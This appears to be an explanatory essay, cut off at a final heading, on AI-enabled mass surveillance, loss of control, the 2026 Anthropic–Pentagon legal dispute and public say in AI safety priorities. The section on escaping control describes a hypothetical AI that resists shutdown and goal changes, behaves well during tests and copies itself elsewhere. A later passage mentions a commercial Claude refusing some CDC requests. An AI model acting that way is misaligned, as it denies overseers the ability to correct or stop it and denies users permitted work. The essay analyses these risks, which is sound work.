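Replacing the staff also removes a safeguard, because clerks and officers can leak documents, report abuses or refuse an illegal order. Barak notes that Americans might never have learned about the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden, who worked there as a contractor. AI agents would obey whoever controls their training or instructions.

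Rulers can then use what they know to control people. A ruler who can see that a nurse is organising a strike can have her arrested, audited or threatened before it starts, which will deter her colleagues. None of this requires superintelligence. Barak thinks current models can already automate much of a tax agency's work, or are close to being able to. Governments already have police and prisons to act on what they learn.

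This last step depends on a country's institutions more than on its technology. An agency that knows everything about a critic still has trouble jailing him if judges are independent and newspapers can report the case.

### How a system could escape control

The argument about loss of control starts from the fact that language models can behave in ways that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. Neither Anthropic nor the US government disputed this when Anthropic sued the government in 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The risk grows when a model carries out tasks with little or no human supervision.

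Developers train such a model on examples and rewards rather than programming its goal directly, so the goal it learns may only resemble the one they intended. A slightly wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak system but dangerous in a very capable one. The reason is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are.

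An AI system that schedules cranes at a port and one that designs drugs have different goals, but neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off, and both could do better with more computers and money. Each also has a reason to prevent engineers from changing its goal, because it would then stop pursuing the current one. Staying switched on is useful for nearly any task, so a system can have a reason to avoid being shut down even if nobody programs in a survival instinct.

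A system that reasons this way might behave well during tests so that its developers leave it alone, and might copy itself elsewhere before they notice a problem. If it plans better than they do, they may not be able to correct or stop it.

Sceptics can dispute several of these steps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, but 37% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly. These opinions tended to go together, and Field describes two outlooks, which treat AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

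Someone who expects AI to remain a controllable tool has little reason to fear loss of control, but good reason to ask who will control it. The surveillance argument assumes only that AI will work as its operators intend. It also has more historical precedent, since police states have existed and superintelligence does not yet exist.

### When the system obeys and nobody can stop its operator

One of Barak's hypothetical examples helps separate the two dangers. In it, AI agents replace the entire staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The outcome depends on whether the agents obey the head of the agency and whether the head is accountable, meaning that courts, legislators, journalists or voters can discover an abuse and stop it.

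| | The head is accountable | The head is not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| The agents obey | They audit people according to the law. If the head abuses them, a court or a new government can step in. | They audit the head's political enemies, and no clerk leaks the list or refuses to work on it. |
| The agents do not obey | They pursue some goal of their own. Officials want to correct them, but may not be able to. | They pursue some goal of their own. The head may hide the failure, and nobody outside can force a correction. |

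Alignment research that makes AI systems do what their operators intend would fix the problems in the bottom row. It would not help the taxpayer whose name is on the list of enemies, because in that case the system is doing what its operators intend.

Solving misalignment could even make that taxpayer's position worse. A ruler would be foolish to hand the secret police to software that picks targets at random or might turn against the government. Reliable obedience removes this reason for caution. A disobedient system could do still more damage, so this does not show that alignment research is harmful. But solving misalignment would leave the surveillance risk in place and make the technology more attractive to anyone who wants to use it for repression.

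Barak doubts that it would be enough to define alignment as more than obedience and train models to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious clerk would. Suppose the agency gives each of 10,000 agents one taxpayer to audit, along with a plausible reason. Each audit may look justified by itself, because the corruption lies in how somebody chose the names, and no agent sees the whole list. A human auditor who reads the news after work might notice that all her colleagues are investigating members of the same party, but a model that starts afresh with each task has no such opportunity.

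However, the more freely a system refuses its operators' orders, the harder it is for honest operators to correct it when its judgement is wrong. A developer who wants to protect against both bad rulers and bad machines has to decide which orders a model should refuse and who can change those rules.

### Where the two worries meet

Surveillance and loss of control could both leave a very small number of people or AI systems with a great deal of power. Each could also make the other worse. If a government connects an AI to a system that can watch and pressure every citizen, and that AI is misaligned, it would already have the tools it needs to keep people from shutting it down.

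Gradual disempowerment lies somewhere between these two worries. It means humans losing influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work that once made them necessary. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, tax collectors and workers, and have had to keep enough of them content. If machines do those jobs, a government can more easily ignore its citizens. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or any official planning it. Surveillance speeds up the process by making it harder for people to organise as they lose bargaining power.

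The safety field's proposal to ban superintelligence could lead to the surveillance state that people who support a ban out of fear for their liberties hope to avoid. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ban has to stop everyone, including secret projects. Enforcing it would mean searching for those projects, and a state with the power to find every hidden AI programme could also uncover much else that people keep private.

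Supporters of limits can reply that inspectors would need to monitor data centres rather than people. Training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can count chips and check power use without reading anyone's messages, much as nuclear inspectors check enrichment plants. Barak adds that AI can help people monitor those in power, and that developers can build cryptographic and privacy protections into it.

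This is a good answer as long as dangerous systems require giant data centres. If better methods let a small team train one on a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to search many more premises, eventually including ordinary offices. The answer is weaker still for rules about how people use AI, because companies already monitor their customers to enforce them. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. To detect a would-be bomb-maker's prompts, software has to check everyone else's too. How much privacy people lose to AI safety therefore depends a lot on whether governments limit the training of models or their use.

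### The public, AI experts and safety researchers

In surveys that compare experts with the public, the experts are usually AI experts in general, most of whom don't work on safety. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024. One covered 5,410 randomly recruited American adults. The other covered 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

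| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
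| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts were far more optimistic about AI overall, but they shared several of the public's specific worries. Both groups commonly worried about inaccurate information, bias, impersonation and the misuse of personal data, which is the closest these results come to surveillance. Since experts also worry about personal data, that worry is hardly a sign of technical ignorance. Both groups were also more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

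On one question about jobs, the experts were more pessimistic than the public. Among experts, 62% expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told the AP about his fears, was closer to expert opinion than most of the public was.

The expert sample represents only the people who replied, and their answers are more than two years old. Experts' views also seem to vary by employer. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

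*Charting the AI Perception Gap*, a 2026 study published in *AI and Society*, compared how academic experts and members of the public rated 71 scenarios. Here too, the experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

Neither comparison shows much about safety researchers, who are a small minority of AI experts, but Field separated them from academics and people in industry. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers also disagreed more strongly that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. All three groups leaned towards agreeing that technical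 researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of the whole sample agreed.

Many of these experts did not know the argument they were judging. According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results don't support that number. They show that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little. By either figure, most experts in the sample could not have explained a central reason for fearing loss of control. The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Ignorance may explain some of their calm, but people who already doubt the risk also have less reason to read about it.

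Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about one in ten replied. The direction of the difference is believable, since people who think AI catastrophes are unlikely rarely choose careers in preventing them, but its exact size is unreliable.

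None of Field's nine statements was about surveillance, so the survey can't show whether safety researchers fear it less than other people do or just regard it as outside their field.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government publicly fought over surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

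The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

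Anthropic gave two reasons for its position on surveillance. The first, the argument about purchased records, was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The second was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a worry about misalignment that would apply even if every official involved were honest.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes that label as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the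 Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

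The Pentagon had a serious argument about operational uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that armed forces can't plan around a tool whose vendor reserves control over lawful uses of it. Something similar had happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out the head of a private company.

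That argument is strongest where the law already protects people. Amodei complained that the law doesn't yet cover what AI can do with data the government may lawfully buy. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection. The public record contains no announced plan for mass surveillance, and asking for freedom to do anything lawful is different from having such a plan. But 17 former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Avril Haines, have since told a court that the Pentagon never explained why it should have this capability or how it could use it lawfully.

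### Barak and OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. Barak, an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, wrote his essay in response. He called Anthropic's possible designation as a supply-chain risk "terrible" and said he would have preferred AI companies to work on science and health care before weapons or spying.

According to Barak, the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of commercially available data about people in the United States. OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, for the time being, and its leaders promised to announce any change. The contract did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it did not apply to the FBI or immigration enforcement, which belong to other departments.

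Barak trusted the wording less than the safeguards OpenAI could build and the engineers it could station with the user. He argued that these safeguards need not be perfect, because mass surveillance requires many requests. This works if each forbidden request has the same independent chance of being caught. Even if a filter catches only 1% of them, the probability that 1,000 all get through is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But the chances may not be independent, since a filter that fails to recognise one disguised request will probably miss the next thousand like it. An alarm is also useful only if it reaches somebody willing to act, and Barak himself warned that secrecy makes abuse in classified work much harder to detect.

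More broadly, Barak proposed that AI companies treat the takeover of democracy, including mass domestic surveillance, as a risk no less catastrophic than bioweapons. They would build tests for it, track the results and disclose at least the process. For example, an evaluation might check whether a model detects that a series of innocent-looking requests adds up to a file on every member of a political party. Barak was confident that researchers could eventually learn to measure such risks, but less confident that they would have enough time.

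### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to permit mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare had prompted the designation, as quoted in Reason's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

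Anthropic drew an unusual mix of supporters in the case. Those who joined briefs on its side included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. These briefs are poor evidence of what ordinary voters think, because lawyers and organised groups write them.

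On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, and most of the memorandum's risk assessment depended on Anthropic having backdoor access to its deployed models. The government had since backed away from that claim. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it after declaring it a danger. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

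Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist at the start of September, though the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that a week later the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models.

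The D.C. Circuit then ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had adequate grounds to doubt whether the military could depend on Claude, given its built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

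In effect, the government argued that a system might not obey its operator, while Anthropic argued that the law might not restrain the operator.

Lin's ruling and the appeals court's both remain in force because they concern designations under separate laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the 17 former officials filed their brief in support a week later. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would decide whether the Pentagon may blacklist a supplier over its terms, but not whether the government may use AI to turn the records it buys into a file on every American.

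## The case for giving the public a say in the agenda

Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated over what AI may do with records about every American, and hardly any Americans took part. People who want the public to help set the AI safety agenda see the same pattern throughout AI, where a few companies and officials choose the risks that everyone else will run and a few specialists choose which of those risks to study.

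The main arguments for giving the public a say are older than the AI safety field. Daniel Fiorino was a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s, when Americans were fighting over nuclear power and toxic waste. In 1990 he published three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about such issues. *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (Kiss, 2014) restates them. The normative reason is that leaving decisions to technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals. The substantive reason is that lay people see problems and solutions that experts miss. The instrumental reason is that public participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results.

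These reasons support giving the public different amounts of power. People with a right to a say keep it even when they make a decision worse, but if the aim is better decisions, officials need to listen only to people who know something useful. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, add that opponents of participation argue on the same three grounds, so Fiorino's scheme classifies the arguments but doesn't show which side is right.

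### The argument from imposed risk

Applied to superintelligence, the normative argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies that try to build superintelligence expose everyone to a risk of serious harm.
2. Most people never agreed to this risk and cannot avoid it.
3. Nobody may impose a serious risk on others without giving them a say.
4. Whoever decides which AI risks to study and guard against helps to decide which risks people bear.
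5. The public should therefore have a say in the AI safety agenda.

The case for giving the public a say doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since mass surveillance is a serious harm too. Some people deny that existential risk from AI is serious, including the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called it a "ghost story" (quoted in Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

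Someone who is afraid of flying can take the train, but nobody can escape a runaway superintelligence by moving to another country. People have agreed to this risk only in a weak sense, through governments that allow companies to develop AI. A voter who chooses between two candidates because of food prices has said almost nothing about AI. Fiorino noted in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) that each person's influence shrinks further as governments take on more tasks and the issues become more technical.

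The principle that nobody may impose a risk on others without giving them a say needs to be stated more carefully. If it means that every individual must consent, it rules out almost everything people do, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk. It would also rule out both building superintelligence and banning it, since a ban imposes a risk on people with diseases that AI might help to cure.

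A more plausible version requires a fair collective procedure, in which even people who lose a vote have had a say. Fiorino cites the risk researchers Steve Rayner and Robin Cantor, who proposed replacing the question "How safe is safe enough?" with "How fair is safe enough?" They wanted to know how a society obtains consent from the people who bear a risk, who is liable if something goes wrong, and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust.

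### How much people need to understand

Medicine suggests a reasonable standard for how much people need to understand before they can consent to something. A patient who agrees to heart surgery needs to know roughly what could go wrong and what the alternatives are, but not how to perform the operation. By this standard, a voter could have a view on superintelligence without following the argument for instrumental convergence, which most of the experts in Field's survey barely knew. She would need to know that many researchers fear losing control, that others disagree, and what society might give up by waiting.

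People also need to understand more to give valid consent than to refuse. If a surgeon tells a patient nothing about an operation, the patient's signature on the form isn't valid consent, but her refusal still counts. Similarly, if the public doesn't understand superintelligence, nobody can claim that the public has accepted the risk. The analogy is limited because a patient who refuses surgery mostly affects herself, while voters who refuse a technology out of confusion also deprive other people of its benefits.

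The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson sets an easier test in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Citizens need to judge which experts to trust and whether the trustworthy ones agree, but they don't have to assess the science themselves. People can fail this test too. Fiorino describes Dorothy Nelkin's research on two disputes, over a nuclear plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's airport, in which people trusted the experts who supported their own position. Looking for agreement among experts also doesn't help much with superintelligence, because the experts are divided.

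### From building AI to studying it

The argument from imposed risk is weakest where it connects the safety agenda to the risks people bear. A company that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on others, but a nonprofit researcher who studies why models deceive people does not. Similarly, a biologist who chooses to work on malaria doesn't owe cancer patients a vote on that choice. The argument therefore gives the public a strong claim to decide whether companies may build superintelligence, but a much weaker claim to choose what a privately funded institute studies.

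However, some safety researchers do more than study, and the public has a stronger claim to a say in the field's agenda as the field gains power. Those at AI companies help decide which dangers to test a model for before its release. If they test whether it can help a terrorist make a virus, but not whether it can help a government track its critics, they have decided for everyone which danger could delay the release. Others in the field draft laws or campaign for a worldwide ban that could affect everyone's privacy.

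Choosing a research topic also depends partly on values. According to *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), the standard view among philosophers is that scientists should try to confine their values to choices such as which problems to work on and how to apply the results. A chemist should keep her politics out of her measurements, but she has to use her values to decide whether to work on batteries or explosives. Likewise, researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users, but they can't determine by experiment whether preventing deception matters more than preventing surveillance. Specialists know more than other people about how likely each harm is, but that doesn't give them special authority to decide how much each one matters.

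### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

A classic case for the substantive reason comes from Cumbria, in the hills of north-west England. In the late 1980s, the sociologist Brian Wynne and colleagues interviewed sheep farmers there about the government's response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and Wynne published the results in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026), by Nisbet, one of the scientists who later discussed the problem with farmers, continues the account to 2012.

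In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the British hills. The government assured people that their health was not at risk. On 13 May its officials found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June they banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks. With similar bans elsewhere, the restrictions covered more than four million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock.

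Three weeks seemed long enough because a lamb excretes half of its caesium about every 12 days. A lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit in a week and reach about 450 in three, provided it stopped eating caesium. The government's scientists expected the soil to trap the caesium and keep it out of new grass, but they were relying on research into lowland clay. Caesium passes easily from the peaty soil of the hills into the grass, as the Food Standards Agency explains. The sheep kept eating it, and on 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended 26 years after the accident.

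The farmers knew how a hill farm works. Officials told them to keep their lambs until the radioactivity fell, but the farmers didn't have enough good pasture. Waiting also lowered the price of the lambs, which provided their only significant income of the year. A farmer decided when to sell by watching prices, the grass and the condition of the animals, but the officials wanted at least five days' notice. The farmers were used to uncertainty and distrusted scientists who expressed none.

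Some wondered whether the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below them, where there had been a major fire in 1957. Nobody had measured radioactivity in the nearby hills before Chernobyl, so officials had no earlier readings to show them.

The scientists were wrong about the soil, and officials were wrong about how farmers could manage their flocks. The farmers could have corrected the second mistake, but correcting the first would probably have taken a soil scientist who knew peat, and a shopkeeper in London could have corrected neither. The case is therefore good evidence for consulting people who know the place where a policy will apply, but weaker evidence for consulting the public in general. Collins and Evans re-examined the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* while trying to separate expertise from political rights. Their theory sometimes supports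 more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less.

Consultation didn't end the restrictions either. In 1997 scientists discussed alternatives with farmers and other groups, including a treatment that reduces how much caesium sheep absorb. The participants rejected many of them, partly to protect the natural image of hill lamb. The restrictions ended after international experts advised governments to consider the radiation dose people received as well as the contamination of the meat. A new assessment put the dose to the most exposed consumers at no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. Consultation did help restore trust. Farmers took part in the measurements, discussed the results, and came to respect local scientists who admitted what they didn't know.

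People who work with AI may have knowledge like the farmers'. A company testing software that reviews benefit claims might assume that a clerk will check every refusal. A clerk could tell the company that she has ninety seconds for each case and accepts nearly everything the software suggests. But nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so the substantive reason applies more strongly to surveillance and job losses than to loss of control.

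### What people weigh besides deaths

Experts often measure a risk by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill. Suppose one technology kills 100 people a year in separate accidents, while another has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone in a town of 10,000. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year, but many people would find the second more alarming.

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained such reactions in a 1987 review. As Fiorino summarises this research, people worry more about risks that are unfamiliar, dreadful or catastrophic, or that threaten future generations. They also object more to risks they cannot control and that others impose on them, especially if those others profit. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, and experts expected it to cause no cancers, but it had large social consequences because people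 took it as a sign of worse to come.

Experts in the debate over nuclear power called the public's views "irrational" and even "insane", according to Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* (2018). Slovic argued that these views had a complexity missing from the experts' judgements. Fiorino went further, seeing concern for fairness and control as an assertion of democratic values.

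Some evidence supports this reading. In a survey of five Massachusetts towns, offers of compensation had almost no effect on people's willingness to accept a hazardous waste facility, while letting local officials and citizens inspect it regularly had the greatest effect of any proposal. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) reports that many people in Nevada thought it unfair to store the nation's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain because their state had no nuclear power plants. A more accurate estimate of cancer deaths would not have addressed that objection.

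The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, treats many departures from expert judgement as mistakes. Each reading can be right in different cases. A smoker who thinks he is safe because he has smoked for forty years is making a mistake, and better information might change his mind. Someone who opposes government surveillance because nobody can hold the agency to account may already know all the facts.

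An AI safety agenda based only on expected deaths would give extinction far more weight than surveillance. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a government that reads everyone's messages might kill nobody. Fairness and control are also reasons to take surveillance seriously, but a count of deaths leaves them out.

Slovic's findings don't support every concern on the public's list equally, however. They suggest that superintelligence should alarm people more than almost anything else, because it is unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic, outside most people's control and a threat to future generations. Yet Americans tend to rank extinction below other harms from AI, probably in part because many of them don't expect it to happen. If so, its low rank partly reflects a factual judgement about probability, which specialists are entitled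 to dispute.

### Whether participation makes decisions more legitimate

The instrumental reason appeals to officials and companies that need public acceptance. Webler and Tuler give the example of an agency that consults people to avoid costly lawsuits. AI companies also need public acceptance, because few Americans trust them to make decisions about AI.

Past efforts to involve the public have had mixed results. In the 1970s, the US Army Corps of Engineers opened its planning to the public. People rated the process highly but still disagreed with the projects, and the Corps lost much of its interest in open planning. Around the same time, the Swedish government supported study circles on energy, which attracted about 80,000 people. The government expected better information to reveal underlying agreement on expanding nuclear power, but attitudes barely changed, and many participants were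 more confused afterwards.

An EPA experiment in 1983 went a little better. A copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, emitted arsenic that the agency expected to cause about four new cases of lung cancer a year. The best available equipment would cut this to about one, but the cost would close the plant, on which the local economy depended. No technical method can determine how many jobs are worth three cases of cancer, so the agency held workshops to ask residents. Some people who breathed the arsenic but didn't need the jobs became more sympathetic to those who did. Participants still knew little about the health risks at the end, and critics attacked the head of the agency for handing residents the problem. The plant closed in 1985 for economic reasons, so nobody found out whether residents would have accepted a decision.

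These cases suggest that participation can improve how people see an institution or each other, but won't make them like a policy they oppose. It also takes time and money, and the National Academies warn that groups that benefit from delay can exploit the process. Fiorino liked the idea of panels of randomly chosen citizens, an early form of citizens' assemblies, but did not want to give them the final decision.

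### Who is missing from the field

Some critics think that people already harmed by AI should set the priorities, and that asking the general public is not enough. According to Transformer, the AI safety field barely represents first-generation graduates who cannot find work, women whose faces appear in fake pornography, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and now trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks, "How do you know how I feel?" The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has complained that the dominant discussion of AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised communities.

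The critics' best argument is that a narrow group will overlook dangers its own members don't face. A well-paid researcher in San Francisco is unlikely to lose welfare payments because of a software error or to attract the attention of immigration police, so these dangers can seem minor next to superintelligence, which threatens researchers as much as anyone. People whom AI has already harmed also have evidence about how companies behave when their products hurt someone. If a company ignores a woman who asks it to stop its software from producing fake nude pictures of her, its promises about superintelligence deserve less trust.

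The critics' argument depends on the principle that the people who suffer most should have the most influence, which conflicts with giving every member of the public an equal vote. Content moderators and victims of fake pornography are small minorities, and a majority could easily vote to spend the money on something else.

It also matters whether the field is right, since a narrow group can still notice a real danger, as a handful of astronomers might notice an approaching asteroid. Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether existential risk is real. If it is not, the case for moving resources to present harms is strong, but if it is, silencing the people who work on it would be a serious mistake. That is a good reply to anyone who wants the field to stop working on extinction risk, but it is less effective against critics who accept the risk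 and want researchers to spend, say, half their time studying surveillance.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can consult future victims who have not been born. If superintelligence killed everyone in 2045, the dead would include children born between now and then. Kiss describes the same problem in environmental politics, where critics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that future generations cannot join the open discussion he thought legitimate decisions require. A rule that the worst affected should set priorities will favour people who have already suffered if it counts only those who can speak now.

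But the absence of future people doesn't give safety researchers the right to speak for them. Nobody elected the researchers to that role, and future people cannot dismiss them if they do it badly. An oil company could also claim to speak for future generations, on the grounds that they will want cheap energy. Slovic's research suggests that lay people already give future generations some weight, so it is reasonable for lay people to help represent those generations. Many of the people who would be harmed in the future are also alive now. A twenty-year-old content moderator in Nairobi may have to live with whatever AI companies build over the next fifty years, and she could take part in discussions about it if invited.

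## The case for public campaigns, and the dispute over their message

A right to a say over superintelligence doesn't guarantee people any influence on it, so campaigners make a more practical argument, that governments won't restrain AI companies until voters demand it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky called for strict global rules on AI development. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a reply on the same forum, asked how such rules could pass without a political movement.

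### Why campaigners want voters on their side

AI companies have far more money and access to officials than their critics. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Those figures appear in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. A group that opposes Leading the Future received $20 million, but that money also came from an AI company, Anthropic.

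Campaigners also say that direct persuasion has stalled. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) argued that nearly every researcher, official and online commentator who could be persuaded of the danger already had been, while most of the public had never heard the argument. That was too pessimistic about officials. By July 2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. But the head of CeSIA counted only about three who pushed for safety even at some risk to themselves.

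Campaigners hope that voters can change this. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that lobbyists and institutions mostly decide what happens when few voters care about an issue. A senator who privately fears superintelligence has little reason to anger a large donor over an issue that doesn't change how anyone votes. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power".

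### Elmore's outside game

Holly Elmore, who worked on animal welfare before she turned to AI, borrowed that movement's distinction between an inside game, persuading officials and companies directly, and an outside game, building public pressure on them. In 2023 she argued that the AI safety field was playing only the inside game. Its members took jobs at AI companies, tested models with the companies' permission or looked for posts in government.

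Animal advocates use both negotiation and public pressure. The Humane League negotiates welfare pledges with food companies but also holds protests, and more radical activists may break into farms at night to film the animals. A company that might face the radicals has a good reason to sign a pledge with the moderates. Elmore expected something similar in AI. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities depend on AI companies for access, but if the public demanded independent tests, the companies would need the testers.

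Elmore also expected calls for a pause to make smaller demands look moderate and to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their systems were safe. Even rules that only slow companies down could help, since delay was her aim. Federal agencies in the United States, for example, take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, which most people would consider a drawback of regulation.

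The comparison with animal welfare is weak because a food company can stop caging its hens and still sell eggs, while an AI company that pauses has to stop its main work and so will fight much harder. Outside pressure is more likely to win independent testing than to win a pause. Elmore worried most that AI would become a partisan issue. She feared that if Trump backed a pause, his opponents might start to favour faster development.

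Even people who want to inform the public disagree about protests. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* warns that a small protest may be the first thing people hear about the danger, and that they will then associate the danger with cranks. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had been drawing a steady 25 to 40 people. A PauseAI supporter replied that big protests almost always grow out of small ones, but nobody in the discussion offered more than examples as evidence. Another commenter remembered mass protests in Germany, over a railway station and over internet freedom, that did not build up from smaller ones, though someone else pointed out that the region around the station had a long history of environmental protest.

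### Whether a slogan can be honest

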